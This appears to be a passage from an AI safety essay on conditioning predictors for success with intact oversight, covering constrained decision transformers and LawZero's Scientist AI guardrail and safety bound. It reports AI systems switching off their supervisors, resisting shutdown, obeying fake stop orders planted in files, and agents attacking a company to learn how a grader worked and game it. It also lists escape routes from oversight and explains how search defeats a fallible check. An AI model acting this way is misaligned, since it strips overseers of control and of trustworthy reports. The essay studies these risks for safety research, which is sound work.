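RCDT does better partly because, like a model retrained on its own successes, it is no longer a pure predictor. It gives more weight to records with high returns and low costs, estimates the future return and cost of each action, and adjusts a penalty when the estimated cost is too high. Its training therefore favours actions for their expected effects.

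### A limit isn't a target

In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) identify another reason the CDT is unreliable. A user who enters a cost of 20 means "at most 20", but the model learned from records labelled with their exact costs. It therefore imitates attempts with a cost of about 20, which may be rare and are close to breaking the limit.

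Su and colleagues illustrate this with a car that loses safety points above a speed of 10. A model trained only on driving at exactly 10 constantly overcorrected and often went too fast. Their system, B2R, sets a limit on lost points, discards every recorded attempt that exceeds it, and gives the rest the same starting budget. With a limit of 20, an attempt that lost 5 points gets labels that start at 20 and end at 15. The model can then learn from every attempt within the limit.

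B2R kept its average cost within the limit on 35 of 38 tasks. On the SafetyGym tasks, it had a lower average cost than the CDT (0.73 compared with 1.06) but also a lower return (0.42 compared with 0.54). B2R learned only from attempts that satisfied the limit, yet on two tasks in which a car drives in circles, its costs were still about twice the limit. Exact filtering of the records therefore doesn't guarantee that a model trained on them will stay within the limit in new attempts.

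This suggests wording O as a minimum requirement in an oversight query. If a user asks for a programme that "just barely" remained under control, or gives only close calls as examples, the query selects plans with no margin for error.

### Naming what to avoid

Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Prompting Decision Transformers for Zero-Shot Reach-Avoid Policies*, put the condition in the prompt. Their model, RADT, receives a goal, a list of regions to avoid and a marker indicating that the attempt should stay out of them. It does not need reward or cost signals.

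RADT learns from random movements. For each recorded path, a program treats the final position as the goal and draws random boxes as the regions to avoid. It then makes a second copy of the path with different boxes, so that the path avoids all the boxes in one copy and enters at least one in the other. The model trains on the same actions labelled once as a success and once as a failure, which teaches it what the label means.

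In one test, a robot arm had to reach a point without passing through a box that it could physically enter. With boxes of the largest size used in training, RADT reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts and spent 4.9% of its steps inside the box. A comparison method that ignored the box spent 46.2% of its steps there. When Li and Zitnik made the box 1.5 times as wide without retraining RADT, RADT always reached the goal but spent 40.9% of its steps inside the box. A competing method that they retrained for the larger box spent 45.7% of its steps there.

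They also trained RADT on a maze with three regions to avoid and then increased the number. With seven, it still reached the goal 83% of the time but spent 12.7% of its steps in those regions, hardly better than the 14.5% for the method that ignored them. More regions make avoidance harder for any method, but in both tests the model kept reaching its goal while getting worse at satisfying the other condition.

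A third study simulated the reprogramming of heart cells. The model switched genes on or off to move a cell from one state to another, and Li and Zitnik ran it 200 times without restrictions to find the state it visited most often on the way. They then asked it to avoid that state in another 200 runs. The result depended on where the cell started:

- From one starting point, the model avoided the state entirely by taking a longer route.
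- From another, it visited the state less often but couldn't always avoid it, because the cell's responses were partly random.
- From a third, every route passed through the state. The model went through it every time, but spent fewer steps there.

The third result is the most relevant to refusal. Nothing could fully satisfy the request, and the model produced the closest match it could. Passing quickly through a dangerous cell state may be a sensible compromise. A malaria programme that disables its off switch for only a week would be a similar compromise, but the user asked for a programme that never disables it.

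### Has anyone tested oversight directly?

Cost limits and forbidden regions are only stand-ins for oversight. The simulator records whether a car has crashed or an arm has entered a box, and the model cannot corrupt that record. But a plan can mislead the people who report on oversight.

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) comes somewhat closer. An expert reviews each recorded attempt and marks the first unsafe step, if any. A model learns to predict the attempt's total cost from its opening steps, and a sharp rise in the prediction suggests which step caused the problem. A second system then learns to act under a cost limit. The costs therefore come from a person's judgement about when to stop. But the expert reviews finished recordings, so the learner never has a chance to mislead the expert or ignore a stop order.

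*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulates a learner, the "child", that can switch off its supervisor, the "mother", who can interrupt its reward. When the reward for care was less than about 0.82 times the child's own reward, the child no longer violated the study's measure but switched the mother off instead. When its own reward was high, it often switched her off in all five runs of each version where she could stop it, and almost never did so in the versions where she corrected it. This is a clear example of a nearest unblocked strategy that targets the supervisor. However, the child was trained on reward, so the experiment doesn't show what a conditioned predictor would do.

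Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 shutdown evaluations on seven language models. On average, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of stop requests in one set of software tasks, 3.6% in another and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. One model, Kimi K3, treated a budget warning that told it to stop as a reason to finish faster. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the models read, without giving them a way to check the sender. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fakes, while Qwen 3.8 27B, which was far more likely to ignore genuine requests, obeyed none. An oversight condition should therefore specify who can give the order, because a programme that anyone can stop isn't under the ministers' control either.

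None of these studies samples plans from a predictor conditioned on both success and intact oversight and then checks whether oversight stays intact when someone carries out the plans.

The off-switch warehouse from *AI Safety Gridworlds* could provide such a test. Researchers would record players who understand the button, label each game by whether the player reached the goal and whether the interruption still worked, and train a decision transformer on both labels. They could then add another way to escape interruption that the second label doesn't cover, and gradually make the goal harder to reach without escaping interruption. If the three-plan example is right, the model would stop pressing the button when conditioned on the interruption still working, and more of its successes would use the unlabelled escape as the goal became harder to reach without it.

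## Checking a proposed plan for predicted harm

Before carrying out a plan, people need to know how likely it is to succeed and how likely it is to cause harm. Conditioning on success, with or without intact oversight, instead shows what people did in histories where malaria disappeared. Those actions may be signs of good conditions rather than causes of success.

In a hypothetical example, 500 of 1,000 malaria programmes run in countries with strong clinics and 500 in countries with weak ones. Ministers in countries with strong clinics usually feel safe enough to drop the quarterly reviews. The reviews catch mistakes, so dropping them lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points in both kinds of country.

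| | Reviews dropped | Reviews kept |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with strong clinics | 280 of 400 (70%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Successes with weak clinics | 5 of 50 (10%) | 90 of 450 (20%) |
| All recorded successes | 285 of 450 (63%) | 170 of 550 (31%) |
| Success rate if every ministry made this choice | 40% | 50% |

Of the 455 successful programmes, 285 had dropped their reviews. A predictor conditioned on success therefore returns a plan without reviews 63% of the time, compared with 45% before conditioning. But if every ministry dropped its reviews, fewer programmes would succeed. The likelihood ratio of about 2 comes from the clinics, so conditioning can select for weaker oversight even where oversight raises the chance of success.

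The bottom row shows the result of an *intervention*, which sets the ministers' choice and leaves the clinics as they were. In the notation used earlier for inserting an order to stop,

P(success | do(drop reviews)) = 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.40

A user can ask the same kind of question about a harm, such as the ministers losing their power to stop the programme. This method relies on the harm estimate for protection instead of the base distribution.

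To arrive at 40% rather than 63%, a model has to work out that strong clinics lead both to dropped reviews and to success. One critic of Scientist AI, the question-answering system proposed by Yoshua Bengio and others, argued that no amount of data can reveal such causes unless the system takes actions or starts from causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find. For example, causes generally come before their effects, and people are usually right when they describe one thing as causing another. Bengio said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the system could also learn from records of what any agent did and what followed. These replies are good for malaria drugs, which researchers have tested in many trials, but weaker for removing oversight from a very capable AI system, because there are few records of anyone trying it.

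### Claims, facts and consequences

The Scientist AI Predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. It is trained to match the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with broad prior beliefs and updating them on the training data.

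Most training text contains what people said, which may be false. Bengio and colleagues would record each document as a statement made by a particular source at a particular time. They reserve a separate factual form for direct measurements, the results of running programs, and proofs. This form can also express a hypothesis that nobody has observed to be true or false. If a ministry announced in 2031 that it could stop the malaria programme at any time, the data would record the announcement as a claim. "The ministry could stop the programme" would be a separate factual statement, and the Predictor would have to estimate its probability when explaining why the ministry made the announcement.

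A user could then ask whether the programme succeeded, or whether the switch worked, instead of asking for a world that contains a report that it did. If this works, it would be an advantage over prompting a language model. The factual examples come mostly from mathematics, code and science, and the model has to extend the same form to politics and human motives. Where this fails, Bengio expects the Predictor to return uncertain probabilities rather than confident mistakes. The design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the network may represent things it never expresses in words. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting the data must achieve, but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

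The other distinctive requirement is *consequence-invariant* training, which means that nothing in training may favour a Predictor because of the effects of its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup accurately. He could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. To prevent a Predictor from doing something similar, developers train it on a fixed set of past data. They can't choose between versions based on how accurate their forecasts were after release, because a version could score well by making the world easier to predict. They may add later observations to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

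The formal definition uses symmetry. If two futures are equally probable beforehand, swapping them must make no difference to training. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the published forecast slightly changes the odds of each move. A Predictor with the same symmetry couldn't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. But it could hold the number at 0, which stays the same when up and down are swapped. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse for realistic cases. They also say the requirement is hard to verify by testing a model's answers.

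A Predictor trained this way can still forecast the effects of its own answers. The surrounding program queries the Predictor about what would happen if a given answer were released, treating the release as an intervention. Sometimes more than one answer would prove correct if released. For example, ministers might be persuaded to renew or cancel the malaria programme by whichever outcome was forecast. The surrounding program then chooses by a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with less predicted harm. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge in *The Scientist AI* that getting accurate answers to such "what if" questions is still an open problem.

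### The guardrail

LawZero describes the Predictor as "neither sycophant nor schemer", but not a saint either. It can estimate whether an action would break a moral principle without having any preference about it. The *guardrail* supplies the missing preference. Before releasing an answer, the program asks the Predictor for two more probabilities: the chance of a harmful event H if it releases the answer, and the chance if it releases nothing. It then calculates

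rise = logit P(H | do(release)) − logit P(H | do(withhold))

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A negative result counts as zero. If the rise is at least α, a threshold that people have chosen, the program returns "noprediction" instead of the answer.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance of harm if the program releases that figure, so the program withholds it. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7. The table shows other invented cases with α = 1.

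| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7 | Released |
| 0.1% | 5% | 4.0 | Withheld |
| 50% | 70% | 0.8 | Released |

A threshold on log-odds lets the odds of harm grow by a limited factor, here about 2.7. This is strict when harm is unlikely, but when harm is already likely it lets through answers that add 20 percentage points to the probability of harm. The rule also relies on the assumption that releasing nothing is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding is itself risky need separate analysis, and a ministry's response to an outbreak could easily be such a case.

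The same check can apply to actions, with a safe default action in place of silence. The result for a malaria plan depends on who or what receives it. Giving the plan to a committee that will read it adds much less risk than giving it to a program that will carry it out immediately. The query to the Predictor has to specify which of these will happen.

### The safety bound

A guardrail fails if the Predictor itself underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a Predictor that does so dangerously:

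P(dangerous Predictor after t training steps) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A Predictor is *dangerous* if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a second threshold, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. These log-odds use the ideal Bayesian reasoner's probabilities. A_safe applies to everything the system releases, whereas α applies to a single answer.

Training loss measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the ideal ones. Suppose we group a vast number of untrained Predictors, whose internal settings are still random, by their training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C_bad is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share within any group. For example, if R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million at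 every step of training.

In each group, the share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average across groups is too. Whether this limit is reassuring depends on C_bad and R_shell, which nobody can calculate directly.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm requires it to approve 100 risky replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative and don't assume independence in the theorem. But a Predictor that always overlooks one kind of manipulation would make all 10,000 mistakes because of that blind spot. If one Predictor in 1,000 had it, R_shell would be at least one in 1,000.

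C_bad should be small because training contains no signal about consequences, so it does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. It could still favour them by accident if a feature that training rewards happens to correlate with underestimating harm. Researchers could look for dangerous Predictors among many trained models with similar loss. This search could refute the claim that they are rare by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim even if it found none.

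One harmful event H that Bengio and colleagues consider is escape from human oversight, in which the system meaningfully reduces people's ability to inspect it, retrain it or shut it down. For example, it might copy itself to an outside server, set up communication channels outside the audited system, or persuade operators to turn off monitoring. They argue that escape would require a coordinated pattern of wrong safety judgements across many questions or users.

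The argument from coordination is plausible for a long campaign of persuasion. But a plan with one harmful step might need only one wrong judgement, which would make the argument much weaker. The theory also covers harms that require a few very large errors instead of many small ones, which might include an obvious lockout. It gives less reason for confidence about a subtle step that looks harmless on most of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

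### What the bound leaves out

The bound covers only the case where the Predictor's own errors add up to something like a hidden goal. It doesn't cover agentic programs built on the Predictor, which can pursue a goal by asking it thousands of questions even if every answer is honest. It also doesn't cover misuse by people who remove the guardrail to get a harmful plan.

The designers also choose H. If they define harm as deaths and injuries, a malaria plan that locks ministers out of the control system without hurting anyone can pass. Bengio and colleagues say that H doesn't have to be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis, not the Predictor's training. They are right about training, but someone who searches for plans that pass the guardrail will tend to find plans that cause harms H omitted. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand such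 a search would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

**Many small releases** can also add up to a large risk. Suppose the programme asks for a decision every quarter for ten years, and each answer raises the log-odds of losing oversight by 0.2. With α = 0.25, the guardrail releases all 40 answers. If the increases add together, the chance of losing oversight rises from 0.1% to about 75%. To keep the total rise below 0.7, which would roughly double the odds, each answer would have to add less than 0.02, and a real Predictor's estimates might not be accurate enough to detect so small a rise. The paper suggests dividing a fixed risk budget among the releases, but leaves the details to future work.

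The bound is also relative to the ideal reasoner's probabilities. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, even a perfect approximation of that reasoner will miss it. A developer who starts from an existing language model can't claim the guarantee, because the theory requires training from scratch.

An honest Predictor may therefore accurately describe a plan that avoids shutdown. If a user asks which plan a successful malaria programme was probably following, and most successful programmes locked out the ministers, the honest answer is a plan that locks them out. Honesty makes the description less likely to hide the lockout, but it doesn't change how many successful programmes included one.

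Fornasiere and colleagues suggest two restrictions for a public version. Users could ask questions only in the factual form, and they couldn't ask what agents would do, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position. The second restriction would probably rule out asking how the AI systems running a malaria programme behaved. It would still allow users to write their own plan and ask whether it would work, so someone with a thousand plans from another model could submit them one by one.

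### A request for a cure

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI as a safer path than general-purpose agents. The critic mentioned above objected that the system could return a dangerous plan when asked how to cure cancer. The plan might include building an AI agent to find the cure, and building that agent might really be the most likely way to succeed.

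Another participant in the discussion of the 2025 proposal gave a good answer to a stronger version of the objection, that an oracle is as dangerous as any agent once someone acts on its advice. If people start refusing plans that mention building an agent, a system pursuing an outcome has an incentive to stop mentioning it, but an oracle doesn't, because it isn't pursuing an outcome. The reader of the cancer plan can therefore strike out the dangerous step, or ask what would follow from it, without the oracle adapting to get around each precaution.

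This answers the claim that acting on a prediction makes the predictor an adversary, but it doesn't make the cancer plan safe. The person who raised the stronger objection pointed out that many people will use the answers directly, for instance by asking what code to put in a robot and then installing it. The defender of oracles agreed that connecting an oracle to the world in a feedback loop could produce dangerous agency, but considered a written plan much less worrying.

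The guardrail adds a safeguard because the program can estimate how likely harm is if someone follows the plan. A good estimate would reveal the step that creates an uncontrolled agent. The safety of the request for a cure then depends mainly on how many bad plans someone submits to the check and whether it catches them.

### Building an agent from two questions

Companies want systems that act, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a Predictor could be the basis for one. A program would query the Predictor on how likely a proposed action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to choose what to do. This resembles asking for success with oversight intact, except that the query is about an intervention. The mathematics published in 2026 covers only the Predictor and its guardrail. Bengio said the agent is the most ambitious part of the research programme and might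 take years rather than months.

Taken literally, a single probability for both goals has the same fault as a single score for a "good outcome", because a higher chance of success can make up for a higher risk of harm. Suppose one malaria plan has a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of disabling oversight, while another has a 60% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of disabling it. If success and disabling oversight are independent, the first plan has an 81% chance of achieving both goals and the second about 60%. A program that maximises this probability would pick the first plan, even though it is a hundred times as likely to disable oversight. A separate limit on harm, like the one in the guardrail, would rule that plan out.

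Bengio himself raised a more fundamental worry that if developers train the agent's policy separately from the guardrail, and the policy is much more capable, it may find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. He compared this to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. Neural networks always make some mistakes, so the guardrail will always have some that the policy could find.

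He replied that the Predictor would estimate how reliable each of its answers was, and the program would reject any question whose answer was unreliable. Developers would also train the policy and the guardrail together, as one network answering two kinds of question, and would avoid optimising the policy where the guardrail was uncertain. He conceded that no guardrail can withstand a completely adversarial opponent, but said that developers who train both the policy and the guardrail don't have to create such an opponent.

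The third part was that the guarantee doesn't formally depend on the uncertainty estimates, which only improve the odds. The mathematics is meant to show that the agent has an exponentially small chance of achieving any "challenging and harmful" goal, meaning one that a randomly initialised network could achieve only by extraordinary luck. Training starts from such a network and penalises departures from the Bayesian ideal. Since a harmful agent would have to depart far from that ideal, training should push the network away from harm. Adding random noise during training is one condition that would help establish the guarantee.

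This is a serious answer to the danger of training a policy against a guardrail, but a less complete answer to the danger of searching for plans after training. A program can still generate thousands of plans, check each one, and keep the passing plan with the highest predicted success. Even if nobody has trained the network to exploit the guardrail's mistakes, this search can select a plan that the guardrail wrongly passes. Using one network for both jobs may also mean that the same error makes a plan look both good and safe.

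### Searching against a fallible check

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the component that generates ideas doesn't have to be trustworthy as long as a neutral one evaluates them. They draw on the theory of proof systems, in which a limited but reliable verifier can make good use of advice from a powerful but untrusted prover. This approach works very well for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof with almost no chance of error, but an estimate of harm is much less reliable.

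If a check misses 0.1% of bad plans, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of n bad plans passes is

1 − 0.999^n

With 1,000 bad plans, this is 63%. The right-hand column below shows the effect of Bengio's first proposal, assuming that the Predictor flags nine out of ten of its mistaken predictions as unreliable and the program rejects those plans.

| Bad plans submitted | At least one passes, 0.1% missed | At least one passes, 0.01% missed |
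|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

If we know when the check is unreliable, it is as safe against 10,000 bad plans as it was against 1,000 without that knowledge. A program that can generate ten times as many plans cancels out this gain.

The risk of choosing a bad plan also depends on how the program selects from the plans that pass. Suppose there are also 100 safe plans, all of which pass. If the program picks an approved plan at random, it gets a bad one about 1% of the time at the original error rate. If it picks the plan with the highest predicted success, and bad plans score higher because they remove an obstacle, it gets a bad one 63% of the time. Considering fewer plans and giving less weight to predicted success when choosing among them therefore reduces the risk, even if nobody can improve the check.

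In practice, a check's mistakes are seldom independent. If the check always underestimates the harm from one method, every plan that uses the method passes, and a search has to find that method only once. But submitting 1,000 near-copies of a plan that the check assesses accurately gains almost nothing. The 63% figure therefore illustrates how search weakens a check and is not an estimate for any actual system. A searcher who learns from each rejection could need far fewer than 1,000 attempts.

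A recent incident suggests that capable agents study the checks they expect to face. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe cybersecurity tests at OpenAI in which agents found a shortcut to the correct answers but believed that an automated grader would inspect their activity records and reject answers obtained that way. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the grader worked and make their results look legitimate. The grader actually checked only the answers. Because these were goal-directed agents and not pure predictors, the incident is evidence about what a guardrail may have to withstand rather than about how a Predictor would behave.

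Lu and Bengio treat the Predictor as one layer among several. In their example, an agent proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the weakness, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. The surrounding software compares these estimates with preset limits and can then approve the patch, refer it to a person or return the plan for revision. Each revision is another candidate, so the number of revisions also needs a limit.

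Other layers can make up for some of the Predictor's mistakes if their own mistakes are independent of the Predictor's, as with repeated checks on intact oversight. An independent second check that also missed 0.1% of bad plans would cut the chance that at least one of 1,000 bad plans gets through from 63% to 0.1%. Lu and Bengio also recommend controlling which tools, permissions and network connections an agent has. These controls don't depend on predicting harm correctly. If the malaria programme has no access to the system that controls its off switch, it can't use that system to disable the switch, even if the guardrail has approved a plan to do so.
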